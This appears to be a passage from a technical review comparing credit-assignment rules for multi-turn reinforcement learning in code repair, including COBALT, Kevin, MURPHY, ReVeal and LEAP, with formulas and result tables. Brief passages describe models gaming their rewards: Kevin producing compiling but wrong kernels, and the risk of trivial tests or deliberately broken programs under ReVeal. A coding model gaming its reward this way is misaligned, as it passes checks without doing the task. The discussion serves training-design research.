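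With five programs per turn, the 1B μCode model solved 50.7% of MBPP problems and 41.7% of HumanEval problems, 2.8 and 2.1 points more than Multi-STaR. For the 8B model, μCode and Multi-STaR were about level, at 68.8% and 68.6% on MBPP and 62.2% and 63.2% on HumanEval. Most of the benefit of the extra programs came from the public tests. When the 1B μCode model picked one of its five programs at random at each turn, it solved 37.9% of MBPP problems. Picking one that passed the public test raised this to 49.8%, and adding the verifier raised it to 50.7%.

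The verifier seems to have mattered more in training. Jain and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the target program for the 1B model: the program the verifier ranked highest, a program known from the tests to be correct, or a mixture of both. Using the program known to be correct gave the worst results. The verifier's top-ranked program did best on MBPP and about as well as the mixture on HumanEval. This is odd because the ideal expert in the theory is a program that passes all the tests. The verifier may have helped because it also supplies a target for problems with no correct program in the pool, or because its top-ranked programs resemble one another and so are easier to imitate. Recoverability doesn't explain the gain, because it applies equally to both kinds of target.

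Jain and colleagues ran only two rounds of training on 374 problems, and they acknowledge that their conclusions may not carry over to larger models or to languages other than Python. The baselines in the table also involve no reinforcement learning, so the results show that relabeling can beat copying successful episodes but do not test RLEF's reward.

### COBALT, step by step

Chen and colleagues released COBALT (contextual bandit learning with offline trajectories) in February 2026. It keeps the idea of recoverability but returns to reinforcement learning. A *contextual bandit* is a one-step decision problem in which an agent sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, and its choice does not affect the next situation. COBALT treats a repair episode as a set of such problems, each consisting of a history and one program to write.

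Chen and colleagues took their problems from TACO, a collection of competition problems, and kept 5,853 for training after cleaning. They first trained two reasoning models, R1-Distill 8B and Qwen3 8B, with ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning, because the original models often repeated themselves endlessly or reasoned in code comments without finishing the program. The improved model then served as the reference model and generated the data.

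The model wrote 16 episodes of up to three turns for each problem. Chen and colleagues dropped problems as too easy if all 16 first attempts succeeded, and dropped episodes in which every program was correct or none was. From the rest, they chose at most four episodes per problem, favoring those with the most varied rewards. They then cut each episode into prefixes. An episode with two failures and then a success yields the problem alone, the problem with the first program and its feedback, and the problem with the first two programs and their feedback. This produced a little over 13,000 prefixes for each model.

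The last stage is GRPO. The model receives a prefix and writes 16 alternative next programs, which form one group. The model never finishes the episode, so later results don't affect the reward.

This arrangement avoids the mixed baselines that Baronio and colleagues get from pooling first and fourth attempts. All 16 programs follow the same history, so their average reward estimates the value of that state. A useless first program also gets no credit for a later success, because the later programs belong to other groups.

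The reward is mostly the program's own result: 1 if all tests pass, 0.2 if at least half do, 0 if some but fewer than half do, and −0.1 if none do. It also includes small adjustments for format and for the length and style of the reasoning. Another term adds a tenth of the difference between the program's pass rate and the best pass rate earlier in the prefix. This term does little to reward progress across turns, because the earlier best is the same for every program in the group and mostly cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average.

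Storing the prefixes also saves time. Ordinary multi-turn training has to generate a program, run it and return feedback before starting the next, and must repeat this whenever the model changes. COBALT collects its episodes once and can then generate all its single programs in parallel. Its training ran on four H100 processors, compared with 288 for RLEF's 8B model, but the two used different models, data and amounts of training. Chen and colleagues' timing comparison also leaves out the time spent collecting the episodes.

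### How far COBALT's guarantee goes

Training on stored prefixes carries a risk. As the model improves, it makes different mistakes from the reference model, so the prefixes gradually stop resembling the situations it will face. Chen and colleagues' theorem addresses this. It compares two objectives, both of which average the reward over $T$ turns. In the full objective $J$, the histories come from the model in training. In the stepwise objective $J_{\text{step}}$, they come from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $\pi_1^*$ be the best policy for the first and $\pi_2^*$ the best for the second. Then

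$$J(\pi_1^*) - J(\pi_2^*) \le 2\sqrt{2}\,(T+1)\sqrt{\eta},$$

provided that no policy under consideration drifts more than $\eta$ from the reference model in any state. The measure of drift is the KL divergence, the same quantity behind RLEF's KL penalty.

The proof starts from the fact that the two objectives are equal for the reference model, because both then use the same histories. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a small change in the policy changes either objective only slightly. The two objectives therefore stay close near the reference model, and the best policy for one can't be far from the best for the other.

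This argument does not use one-step recoverability. The theorem would also hold for a task in which mistakes are permanent, as long as rewards are bounded and the policy stays close to its starting point. Recoverability is the motivation for COBALT, and the theorem gives a separate reason to think old prefixes are good enough.

The guarantee is also loose, so the case for COBALT rests on its experimental results. Chen and colleagues report that the measured KL loss stayed below 0.0005 throughout training. Even if that were the theorem's $\eta$, the bound for three turns would allow a gap of 25 percentage points. With that $\eta$, the policy's success rate on any prefix could not differ from the reference model's by more than 1.6 points. But on held-out TACO problems, the R1-Distill model that went through both stages of training solved 40.0% on the first attempt, compared with 35.6% for the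 reference model. A change of that size requires an $\eta$ of at least 0.004, and the bound then allows a gap of about 71 points. The logged figure is probably an average per token, while the theorem uses the drift over whole programs.

### COBALT's results

Chen and colleagues tested the models on 175 LiveCodeBench problems from January to April 2025. Each score below is the percentage of correct programs after eight rounds of feedback.

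| Training | R1-Distill 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 32.3 |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 27.7 | 34.7 |
| COBALT | 31.7 | 38.5 |
| Single-turn, then COBALT | 31.2 | 37.9 |

COBALT improved on the original models by 9.0 and 6.2 points. Single-turn training alone provided 5.0 and 2.4 of those points, so the remaining 4.0 and 3.8 are a better measure of what the multi-turn prefixes add. Resampling each model's answers gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 3 to 5 points for both remaining gains, though these don't account for variation between training runs. The trained models were also limited to 6,000 tokens per response, compared with 16,000 for the originals.

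The scores at each turn show where the improvement comes from. These are for Qwen3 8B on LiveCodeBench, with COBALT applied after single-turn training:

| Rounds of feedback | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn training only | 29.8 | 32.0 | 33.6 | 34.0 | 34.6 |
| With COBALT | 30.8 | 36.0 | 37.3 | 37.4 | 38.0 |

First attempts improved by only one point, while second attempts improved by almost four. Rewarding each attempt for its own result can therefore teach a model to do better after a failure, even though a failed attempt earns no reward for leading to a later success.

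The training episodes had at most three turns, but scores kept rising with more turns, which Chen and colleagues describe as generalization to longer episodes. Between the third and eighth rounds of feedback, the COBALT models that started with single-turn training gained only 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the model and benchmark. These gains show that the longer histories didn't hurt the models' performance, but most of the repair happened within the first two rounds.

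Chen and colleagues also checked whether COBALT works only on problems where the reference model recovers easily. They sorted 250 held-out TACO problems by the share of the reference model's 16 episodes that contained a correct program, then compared Qwen3 8B's results before and after COBALT. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the gain as a share of the failures before COBALT.

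| Episodes with a correct program | Before | After | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 2.1 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 6% |
| 25–50% | 30.1 | 57.4 | 27.4 | 39% |
| 50–75% | 52.2 | 68.5 | 16.3 | 34% |
| Over 75% | 87.4 | 92.6 | 5.1 | 41% |

They conclude that COBALT doesn't need high recoverability everywhere, since every group improved. But the last column suggests that it helps much less when the reference model rarely finds an answer. COBALT removed more than a third of the failures in the upper three groups, but only about one in seventeen in the lowest.

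"Recoverability" also has a different meaning here. In the theory, every problem with a correct solution is recoverable, because a perfect model could always write that solution next. In this table, it means one model's success rate within three turns, including episodes where the first program was already correct. The table therefore mostly sorts problems by difficulty. For training, Chen and colleagues keep only episodes with a correct program, explaining that the theory's definition assumes an optimal policy and their models aren't optimal.

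### A perfect model has no use for feedback

The optimal policy in the derivation writes a correct program whatever has happened before. It would succeed on the first turn and never see an error message. Every state is worth the same to it, and that is why the derivation can ignore the effect of one attempt on the next. For a real policy $\pi$, a failed attempt that doesn't end the episode is worth

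$$Q^\pi(s_t, y_t) = R(x, y_t) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s_{t+1})\right].$$

The next state $s_{t+1}$ contains the failed program and its feedback, so the second term depends on what the model wrote. That term would probably be higher after the slow but correct program in the remainder problem than after a program based on a complete misreading, but a reward for the attempt's own result leaves it out. Partial credit for tests passed doesn't measure it either. One-step recoverability limits how much a perfect model loses from a mistake, but an imperfect model may still lose something by ignoring the second term.

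Chen and colleagues gave the trained Qwen3 model 572 prefixes from held-out problems and had it write the next program. Its programs passed the hidden tests 25.1% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the reference model's programs in the filtered data. This large improvement shows that learning on the prefixes adds something beyond filtering. But the model is still far from perfect, since in theory it could have written a correct program after every prefix.

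The optimal policy also uses information that no model could have, because it picks the program with the highest $R$, and $R$ includes the private tests. A real model has only the problem statement, which may leave something open, such as the exact output format or the treatment of an edge case. In COBALT's own evaluation, for example, Chen and colleagues removed the sample tests from the LiveCodeBench statements, so a failed test can be the first time the model sees an expected output. Even an ideal programmer would then need the history, and an early attempt has some value as an experiment.

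These objections weaken the proof more than the method. A model trained on histories with many failures still gets direct practice at repair, and COBALT's scores after one round of feedback suggest that the practice works. But the reward doesn't encourage first attempts that are more informative and less likely to be correct. This may matter little on short problems, where the program most likely to pass will often also be a good starting point for a repair.

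Chen and colleagues acknowledge limits to this assumption. One further attempt may not be enough when earlier turns have left the model with too little information, misleading feedback or a basic misunderstanding of the problem. They also assume that the model can produce at least one correct program in an episode, and suggest supervised training first if it can't. The original claim by Jain and colleagues covers code generation in which the model rewrites the whole program at every turn. When a coding agent edits a repository instead, a bad edit stays in the files until the agent finds and reverses it, and the right next step depends on what the agent has already changed. Chen and colleagues leave software engineering benchmarks and other settings with weaker recoverability to future work.

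## Rewarding an attempt for the success that follows it

Later-success credit rewards a failed program for helping later attempts succeed, for example by exposing an edge case or an error. A failed program can therefore earn more than another that fails the same tests if it reveals more useful information.

The idea suits tasks where attempts vary in quality rather than just pass or fail. In July 2025, Baronio and colleagues released Kevin, a model that writes GPU kernels, short programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. A kernel has to be correct, but its purpose is speed. Programmers often break a kernel or slow it down while working toward a faster version.

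One of Kevin's episodes follows this pattern. The task was to write a faster version of some code in the machine learning library PyTorch, which computed a three-dimensional convolution and a few functions that take little compute. Kevin's first kernel was correct and ran 1.06 times as fast as the PyTorch version. The second didn't compile. The third reordered the loops to read memory more efficiently, but ran at only 0.61 times PyTorch's speed. The fourth tried the reordering again, this time correctly, and reached 1.19. The fifth and sixth made minor changes that had no measurable effect. The seventh set the size of the convolution in advance so that the compiler could unroll three inner loops, and reached 1.93.

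A reward based only on each attempt's own result would score the third kernel below the first, even though the third introduced the change that the fourth got right. A single episode can't show that the fourth kernel depended on the third, but this one illustrates why someone might want to give the third some credit.

### Kevin's reward

Each kernel first gets a score of its own:

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + \text{speedup} & \text{if the kernel is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

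The 0.3 is the weight on correctness, and the speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's. A correct kernel that only matches PyTorch scores 1.3, and an incorrect one scores 0 however close it came. Baronio and colleagues chose the weight by experiment. With a weight of 1, training favored correctness over speed, and with a weight of 0, the model's reward stopped improving. They also tried rewarding kernels that merely compiled or ran, but the model then produced kernels that compiled and gave wrong answers.

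The reward for an attempt is the return defined earlier, a discounted sum of its own score and all later ones, with $\gamma = 0.4$. Kevin's training episodes had four attempts. If the first four kernels in the example had been such an episode, their rewards would have been:

| Attempt | Speedup | Own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| 2 | did not compile | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.51 |
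| 4 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

The broken kernel receives some reward, and the slow third kernel receives about as much as the faster one that followed it. Most of the credit goes to attempts close to the success, because the discount reduces a score three attempts later to 6.4% of its value.

The sum also favors early attempts, because it includes more later scores for them. If all four kernels had scored 1, their rewards would have been 1.62, 1.56, 1.40 and 1.00. Kevin's training compares the rewards of all 64 kernels for a task with one average, so a final attempt can fall below it just because no attempt follows.

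Baronio and colleagues did not reward the episode by its last kernel alone, because that kernel may be a risky change that failed after a good one. Rewarding it by its best kernel would leave the later attempts unused in training. They also tested taking the largest discounted score instead of the sum, but chose the sum with $\gamma = 0.4$ because it improved most over eight attempts.

### Training Kevin

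Kevin started as QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons at length before answering. Keeping all its reasoning would add 50,000 to 100,000 tokens to the context within a few attempts, so the model ends each attempt with a short summary of what it changed. The next prompt contains the earlier kernels, their summaries and their test results, but not the reasoning. Each attempt then becomes a separate training sample with its own history and reward. Since the summary is part of the attempt, rewarding the attempt for later success can also reward a summary that helps the model later, which a reward based only on the attempt's own result can't do.

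The training tasks were 180 problems from KernelBench, a benchmark of PyTorch operations to rewrite as kernels. Baronio and colleagues stopped training after 40 steps, partly because longer training tended to make the model produce repetitive nonsense. It appeared first in the final attempt of an episode and then spread to earlier ones. QwQ-32B always begins its reasoning with "Okay," but the model in training drifted to openings such as "Okay Amigos", which was an early sign of the problem. Changing how the loss accounts for length and limiting the size of each update delayed the nonsense until about step 100.

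The models were tested on 100 new tasks, with 16 episodes per task and eight attempts per episode. The single-turn model had the same starting point but was trained only on first attempts, without feedback.

| Model | Correct, best of 16 episodes | Speedup, best of 16 | Correct, average episode | Speedup, average episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 0.53x | 11% | 0.08x |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 82% | 0.85x | 45% | 0.35x |
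| Kevin | 82% | 1.10x | 46% | 0.40x |

Kevin's headline speedup of 1.10x averages the speedup of the fastest correct kernel among 128 for each task, counting a task as 0 if no kernel was correct. In an average episode, Kevin found a correct kernel for fewer than half the tasks, and the mean speedup was 0.40x. Its advantage over single-turn training is concentrated in the largest speedups. Both models beat PyTorch on 43% of tasks, but Kevin's kernels were at least 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch on 20% of tasks, compared with 16% for the single-turn model.

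These results show that practice over several turns helped the model write faster kernels, but they don't isolate the effect of the credit rule. The single-turn model had no feedback during training, and it wrote 16 kernels per task at each step while Kevin wrote 64. Single-turn training also stalled after about 50 steps. Baronio and colleagues think it stalled partly because many kernels were one small fix away from working but scored 0, which taught the model to avoid them.

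Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, kept the reward for later scores but changed the baseline. They trained models to write kernels in Triton, a language similar to Python, and set $\gamma$ to 1, so later scores count in full. If $G_{i,t}$ is the return from attempt $t$ in episode $i$, and $N_t$ episodes for the task have a valid attempt at that turn, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = G_{i,t} - \frac{1}{N_t - 1}\sum_{j \ne i} G_{j,t}.$$

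Third attempts are now compared only with other third attempts, so an attempt no longer gains an advantage by coming early. The average also leaves out the attempt being evaluated. Including it would multiply the update by $1 - 1/N_t$, a reduction of about 6% with 16 episodes and more when few episodes reach a late turn. Liu and colleagues report that setting $\gamma$ to 0 made first attempts substantially worse. Their baseline still mixes attempts with different histories, since one third attempt may follow two programs that almost worked and another may follow two that were far from working.

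### MURPHY's tree of repairs

Kevin's training judges each attempt by the one continuation that happened to follow it. *MURPHY* samples several. The method, which first appeared in November 2025, extends GRPO in four steps:

1. The model writes eight programs for a problem, and the software runs them on the tests.
2. A program that passes every test stops there. For each of the others, the software builds a prompt from the problem, the failed program and its feedback.
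3. The model writes eight repairs for each of these prompts, which can bring the total to 72 programs over two turns.
4. The software passes rewards back from the repairs to the programs they came from.

Every program $v$ starts with a reward $r(v)$, the share of tests it passes. Let $C(v)$ be the set of repairs that the model wrote for it. *MURPHY* offers two rules for the adjusted reward $\tilde r(v)$. The max reward strategy, or MARS, takes the best result found so far:

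$$\tilde r(v) = \max\Big(r(v),\ \max_{u \in C(v)} \tilde r(u)\Big).$$

The mean reward strategy, or MERS, uses a discounted average of the repairs:

$$\tilde r(v) = \frac{r(v) + \gamma \cdot \text{mean}_{u \in C(v)}\, \tilde r(u)}{Z(v)}.$$

A program with no repairs keeps its own reward under either rule. With two turns, $Z(v)$ is 2 for a first program that failed. In longer trees, $Z(v)$ is the number of turns left, including the program's own, so a late repair adds less to the rewards of the programs it descends from.

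Suppose a program passes 40% of the tests, one of its eight repairs passes them all, and the other seven still pass 40%. MARS raises the program's reward to 1, while MERS with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives it 0.41. A program that was correct from the start gets 1 under both rules, so under MARS it gets the same reward as a failing program with one successful repair.

The algorithm then applies the usual GRPO formula to the adjusted rewards within each group of siblings (programs written from the same prompt). The eight first programs form one group, and the repairs of each failed program form their own group. As in COBALT, the algorithm compares programs only with others that had the same history, but it also uses the results of repairs to adjust the reward of the program they repair, which COBALT does not do.

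Rewarding an attempt for a later success can reverse the direction of its update. Suppose two of eight first programs are correct and the other six pass no tests, but three of those six have a successful repair. With own-result rewards, the correct programs have an advantage of +1.73 and all the failures have −0.58. With MARS, the three repaired failures rise to +0.77 and the other three fall to −1.29. The correct programs also drop to +0.77, which weakens the training signal for being right the first time.

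The experiments used MARS to train small models on 1,000 problems from KodCode, a synthetic set of programming exercises. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within three attempts, before and after training.

| Model | HumanEval before | HumanEval after | MBPP before | MBPP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.0 | 52.2 | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 80.1 | 86.6 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
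| Qwen3 4B | 93.5 | 95.7 | 70.9 | 73.3 |

### Pruning the tree

If every program fails, a tree with $G$ programs per prompt has $G^S$ programs in its last layer after $S$ turns. With eight per prompt, the first three layers contain 8, 64 and 512 programs. The tree grows fastest on hard problems, because correct programs, which end a branch, are rare.

*MURPHY* tests two ways to discard programs before passing rewards back. *IntraP* keeps the programs in each group that contribute most to the variance of the group's rewards. *InterP* keeps or drops whole groups of repairs, preferring those with the most varied rewards. Both favor varied rewards because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose members all score the same. The results below are for Qwen3 1.7B, with the number of attempts in parentheses.

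| Version | Programs kept | HumanEval (1) | HumanEval (3) | MBPP (1) | MBPP (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 72 | 79.7 | 86.6 | 44.7 | 62.0 |
| IntraP | 36 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 45.7 | 59.9 |
| InterP | 40 | 77.4 | 86.2 | 44.5 | 61.2 |

InterP kept nearly all of the three-attempt performance, while IntraP lost about two points on each benchmark. Repeated evaluations of the same model typically varied by one or two points, so the ranking is tentative.

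InterP cut the time spent updating the model by 74%, but total time per training step fell by only 21%, from 72.7 to 57.2 seconds, because training still has to generate and run all 72 programs before discarding any. Pruning therefore does little to limit the growth of the tree. A third training turn didn't clearly improve results. The full three-turn tree reached 83.9% on HumanEval and 62.2% on MBPP.

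As a side effect, InterP can also deny credit to the most helpful failed programs. If every repair of a failed program succeeds, the repairs' rewards have no variance, so their group is among the first that InterP drops. The failed program then keeps only its own score.

The computation a tree requires matters more when programs are slow to test. In *LEAP*, Li, Chen and Tang (2026) ran *MURPHY* as a baseline for writing GPU kernels, where every attempt has to be compiled and run on a graphics processor. They judged the full tree infeasible and allowed only one repair per failure. This leaves no alternative repairs to take a maximum or mean over, which removes most of the reason for building a tree.

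### Credit when the model writes its own tests

A failed program is informative only if a test reveals what is wrong with it. In the methods so far, the tests come from the dataset. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to write them itself. After each program, the model proposes inputs and expected outputs, an interpreter runs the program on these tests, and the results go into the next prompt. Because the model writes both programs and tests, the algorithm has to determine which of the two deserves credit for an improvement.

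Let $p_k$ be the share of the dataset's tests that program $k$ passes, with $p_0 = 0$. Let $q_k$ be the share of the model's own tests after program $k$ that are valid, meaning that a known correct solution passes them. The whole episode shares an outcome reward,

$$r_{\text{out}} = r_{\text{format}} + 5\,p_K,$$

where $p_K$ is the last program's pass rate and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for correctly formatted output and −1 otherwise. Turn-aware policy optimization, or TAPO, adds a different bonus for each job:

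$$R_{\text{program } k} = r_{\text{out}} + (p_k - p_{k-1}),$$

$$R_{\text{tests } k} = r_{\text{out}} + q_k + (p_{k+1} - p_k).$$

The last term is zero for tests that no program follows. TAPO subtracts a learned value estimate from these returns and otherwise works like PPO.

Suppose the first program passes 40% of the dataset's tests, three of the model's four tests are valid, and the second program passes all of the dataset's tests. The outcome reward is 6. The first program's tokens get 6.4, the tests' tokens get 7.35, and the second program's tokens get 6.6. The bonus for the improvement goes to the second program and the tests that preceded it, so TAPO rewards the model for finding and fixing the error. The first program, which contained the error, shares in the outcome reward but gets none of this bonus.

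The improvement bonuses also avoid the incentive to delay described earlier. An episode that passes half the tests, then three quarters, then all of them receives rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. These add up to 1, the same total reward as for a correct first program.

The program never receives the reward for the valid tests that follow it. Jin and colleagues point out that the program cannot affect that reward, because the software checks the tests against the known solution. If the program shared the reward, a wrong program followed by good tests would earn credit for the tests. Rewarding tests for correctly judging the program instead would be worse, because the model could earn that reward by writing obviously broken programs that are easy to judge.

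Rewarding only validity would favor trivial tests, which are the easiest to get right. The bonus for improving the next program discourages them, since a trivial test rarely exposes anything to fix. During training, the software runs only the valid tests on the model's program. In normal use, there is no known solution to check the tests against, so the model has to cope with any invalid tests it writes.

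Jin and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with up to three attempts per problem. The share of valid tests rose from about 50% early in training to nearly 88%. On LiveCodeBench problems from February to May 2025, the model solved 34.8% on the first attempt, 36.7% after three and 38.7% after 25. The loop alone didn't help a model with ordinary single-turn training, which solved 33.4% on the first attempt and 33.0% after eight, compared with 37.7% for ReVeal. A model trained in the loop with only the outcome reward reached 36.1%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on TAPO's bonuses.

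### Lucky repairs

A failed attempt can be rewarded for a later success it didn't contribute to. The model may misread the problem and write a wrong program, then ignore that program and write a correct one from scratch. Kevin's rule still gives the first attempt 40% of the second one's score. Discounting reduces this undeserved credit, but it reduces deserved credit by the same factor. As with a final-outcome reward, such errors average out only over many episodes.

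Sampling several repairs of the same failure improves the estimate, by an amount that depends on how the algorithm combines them. Suppose two programs fail all the tests, and each repair passes either all of them or none. Repairs of the first program, an informative failure, succeed half the time, and repairs of the second, a useless one, succeed 10% of the time. With one repair each, the informative failure earns a higher reward in only 45% of cases. The two tie in 50%, and the useless one earns more in 5%. With eight repairs each, averaging the rewards puts the informative failure ahead about 95% of the time.

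Taking the maximum puts the better failure ahead only 43% of the time. With eight tries, even the useless failure has a 57% chance of at least one success, and then both failures usually get full credit. MARS very rarely ranks the worse failure ahead, but it also rewards many failures that only preceded a lucky repair. The two rules perform almost the same when successes are scarce: with success rates of 10% and 1%, both put the better failure ahead in a little over half of cases.

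*MURPHY* argues for the maximum because averaging can obscure rare successes, and in its experiments MARS did as well as or better than MERS after three attempts. Its appendix acknowledges that averaging gives a steadier signal. If the repairs' rewards are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2/|C(v)|$.

The tree also helps judge the repairs themselves. Siblings start from the same failed program and the same feedback, so a successful repair's advantage can't come from a better starting point. If all eight succeed, none gets an advantage, and only the program they came from gets credit.

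Other recent methods also use branching. *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) evaluates each algorithm idea through several implementations, so that one badly written program doesn't make a good idea look bad. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains software engineering agents, addresses the problem that several successful branches can each reward the steps they share. When at least one of the original attempts succeeded, it trains on only the steps after the split in each new branch.

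*REVES* (2026) does not reward the failed attempt. It collects failed answers from episodes that later succeeded, treats them as near misses, and uses them as prompts for single-turn practice at revision. A failed answer that was followed by success only through luck can still be collected, but the only harm is a less useful exercise.

### Making first attempts careless

Even a failure that helps a later attempt succeed may be worth discouraging if the model could have avoided it. Li and colleagues argue that on easy problems, training with repair punishes early mistakes too little, so the model learns to rely on a second chance. The MARS example above has this weakness, since correct programs and repairable failures both ended up at +0.77. With *MURPHY*, all three models did better on their first attempts than before training, on both benchmarks, so any such effect was smaller than the general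 benefit of training, though first attempts might have improved more under another rule.

LEAP, the method that Li and colleagues propose, allows repair only on problems where the number of failed first attempts falls between two limits. It then ranks whole episodes by how quickly they succeeded. An episode's reward is the number of episodes it beats minus the number that beat it, divided by the size of the group less one. With up to two attempts, a success on the second earns

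$$R_{\text{second}} = \frac{N_{\text{fail}} - N_{\text{first}}}{G - 1},$$

where $N_{\text{first}}$ episodes succeed immediately, $N_{\text{fail}}$ never succeed, and $G$ is the size of the group. In a group of eight with one immediate success and six failures, a repaired program earns +0.71. With five immediate successes and two failures, it earns −0.43.

LEAP discounts positive credit for earlier attempts but applies negative credit to the whole episode at full strength. On an easier problem, it can therefore penalize the successful repair along with the mistake. The limits on repair don't fully prevent this. The version that worked best required at least half the first attempts to fail, but a group with four immediate successes, three repairs and one failure meets that condition, and each repair still receives a credit of −0.43.

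## Which way of dividing credit trains better

The credit rules can rank the same two first attempts differently. Suppose a model has two attempts at a problem. In episode A, the first program passes 25% of the tests and the second passes all of them. In episode B, both programs pass 75%. The table gives the credit for each first attempt before the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

| Rule | Episode A | Episode B |
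|---|---|---|
| Final outcome, pass or fail | 1 | 0 |
| Own result | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Kevin's sum, discount 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| MARS (*MURPHY*'s maximum) | 1 | 0.75 |
| MERS (*MURPHY*'s mean), discount 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

Kevin's sum gives more credit in B, although B never solves the problem. No discount between 0 and 1 changes this, because the first attempt earns $0.25 + \gamma$ in A and $0.75 + 0.75\gamma$ in B, so A earns more only if $\gamma$ is above 2. MERS has the same problem because, with one repair per failure, its credit is half of Kevin's sum. B earns more than A because the sum includes partial credit. With pass-or-fail scores, the sum would give 0.4 in A and 0 in B, and Kevin's actual training gave incorrect kernels a score of 0.

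### When the greedy choice loses

An own-result reward is greedy, because it favors whichever program is most likely to pass now. Suppose the model can open with a safe guess or an informative one. The safe guess succeeds 40% of the time, and if it fails, the repair succeeds 30% of the time. The informative guess succeeds only 20% of the time, but its failures reveal so much that the repair succeeds 80% of the time. The chances of solving the problem within two attempts are

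$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.58 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.84.$$

An own-result reward trains the model to make the safe guess, while a final-outcome reward trains it to make the informative one. Later-success credit can favor either guess, depending on the discount. If a success ends the episode, a discounted sum with $\gamma = 0.4$ gives the safe guess 0.472 and the informative guess 0.456, so it wrongly favors the safe guess, as the own-result reward does. The informative guess scores higher only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.43.

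The greedy choice is worse here only because one kind of failure is much easier to repair than the other. If training raised the repair rate after a safe guess from 30% to more than 73%, the safe guess would be the better opening. One-step recoverability is the extreme case, where a perfect model repairs every failure and so gains nothing from an informative one.

### Experiments that change only the rule

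The cleanest comparison of own-result rewards with later-success credit comes from Liu and colleagues' work on Triton kernels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with 16 episodes per task and up to three attempts per episode, then repeated the run with the discount changed from 1 to 0, which turns later-success credit into an own-result reward. With the discount at 0, a substantially smaller share of first attempts produced kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch.

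This result is surprising because rewarding each attempt only for its own result trains first attempts for almost exactly what this measure counts. Liu and colleagues explain that early kernels influence all later ones, so giving them credit for later successes encourages better early work. That would explain better third attempts more easily than better first attempts. Update size may also have contributed. With a discount of 1, a first attempt's return is the sum of up to three scores, and their method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so first attempts get larger updates. They can also get a nonzero advantage when every first kernel fails. A run with a discount of 0 and rescaled advantages would help separate these explanations.

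Baronio and colleagues compared four versions of later-success credit for Kevin: the sum of later scores or the largest discounted one,

$$R_t = \max_{i \ge t}\, \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i,$$

each with a discount of 0.4 and 0.8. The sum rewards a series of good kernels, while the maximum rewards reaching one very good kernel. They chose the sum with a discount of 0.4 for its results over eight attempts, but its first attempts were slower and less often correct, and with fewer attempts the maximum with a discount of 0.8 did better. The best rule therefore depended on how many attempts the finished model would get.

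They had earlier tried two simpler rules. The greedy rule, which scores each kernel on its own result, failed to reward slow or broken kernels that led to fast ones. The other rule gave every attempt the best score in its episode, which ignored what each attempt contributed and used the samples inefficiently. They give no scores to support these reasons, and they say limited compute prevented more thorough comparisons.

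Other work on kernels differs on which attempts should get the most credit. LEAP, by Li and colleagues, gives more positive credit to later attempts because they are often closer to the successful repair. *MusaCoder* (2026) favors the first attempt. Its reward blends the first kernel's score with the best score in the episode, with most of the weight on the first, and it applies the resulting advantage mainly to the first attempt's tokens. Repair then serves mainly to improve first attempts, which makes sense if the user will ask for only one program.

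### The maximum, the mean, and a single final reward

*MURPHY* compares its two rules using the same tree of repairs and the same 1,000 training problems. The table also includes the paper's results for GRPO-MT, which rewards only the final program, and for μCode, which trains the model to imitate the highest-ranked program. All scores are percentages of problems solved within three attempts.

| Training | OLMo 2 7B, HumanEval | OLMo 2 7B, MBPP | Qwen3 1.7B, HumanEval | Qwen3 1.7B, MBPP |
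|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 29.6 | 80.1 | 53.9 |
| GRPO-MT | 41.9 | 33.6 | 82.1 | 58.5 |
| μCode | 41.5 | 31.6 | 83.3 | 56.2 |
| MERS, discount 1 | 41.9 | 34.4 | 85.6 | 60.9 |
| MARS | 52.2 | 39.7 | 86.6 | 62.0 |

For Qwen3, MARS leads MERS by about one point, which is within the variation between repeated runs. For OLMo, it leads by 10.4 points on HumanEval and 5.3 on MBPP. *MURPHY* argues that averaging obscures rare successes. OLMo's larger gap fits that argument because OLMo is the weaker model and its repairs succeed less often, but two models are too few to establish the pattern.

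GRPO-MT differs from *MURPHY* in more than the credit rule. GRPO-MT runs 72 separate episodes per problem, so it writes up to 144 programs, while *MURPHY* writes eight first attempts and up to 64 repairs. GRPO-MT's sample is therefore no smaller, but it tries at most one repair per failure, whereas *MURPHY* tries eight and compares them with one another.

The MERS row helps to separate these effects because it uses *MURPHY*'s tree without the maximum. For OLMo, MERS does no better than GRPO-MT on HumanEval and less than a point better on MBPP, so nearly all of the improvement came from switching to the maximum. For Qwen3, MERS gains 3.5 of the 4.5 points that MARS gains over GRPO-MT on HumanEval, and 2.4 of the 3.5 on MBPP. For that model, the tree may have mattered more than the exact credit rule.

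*MURPHY* doesn't include a version that keeps the tree but scores each program only on its own tests, so it's unclear how much of the Qwen3 gain came from passing rewards back to earlier attempts and how much came from practicing several repairs of the same failure.

### Results by difficulty

*MURPHY* also compares the methods on a recent version of LiveCodeBench, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. These are the percentages of problems solved:

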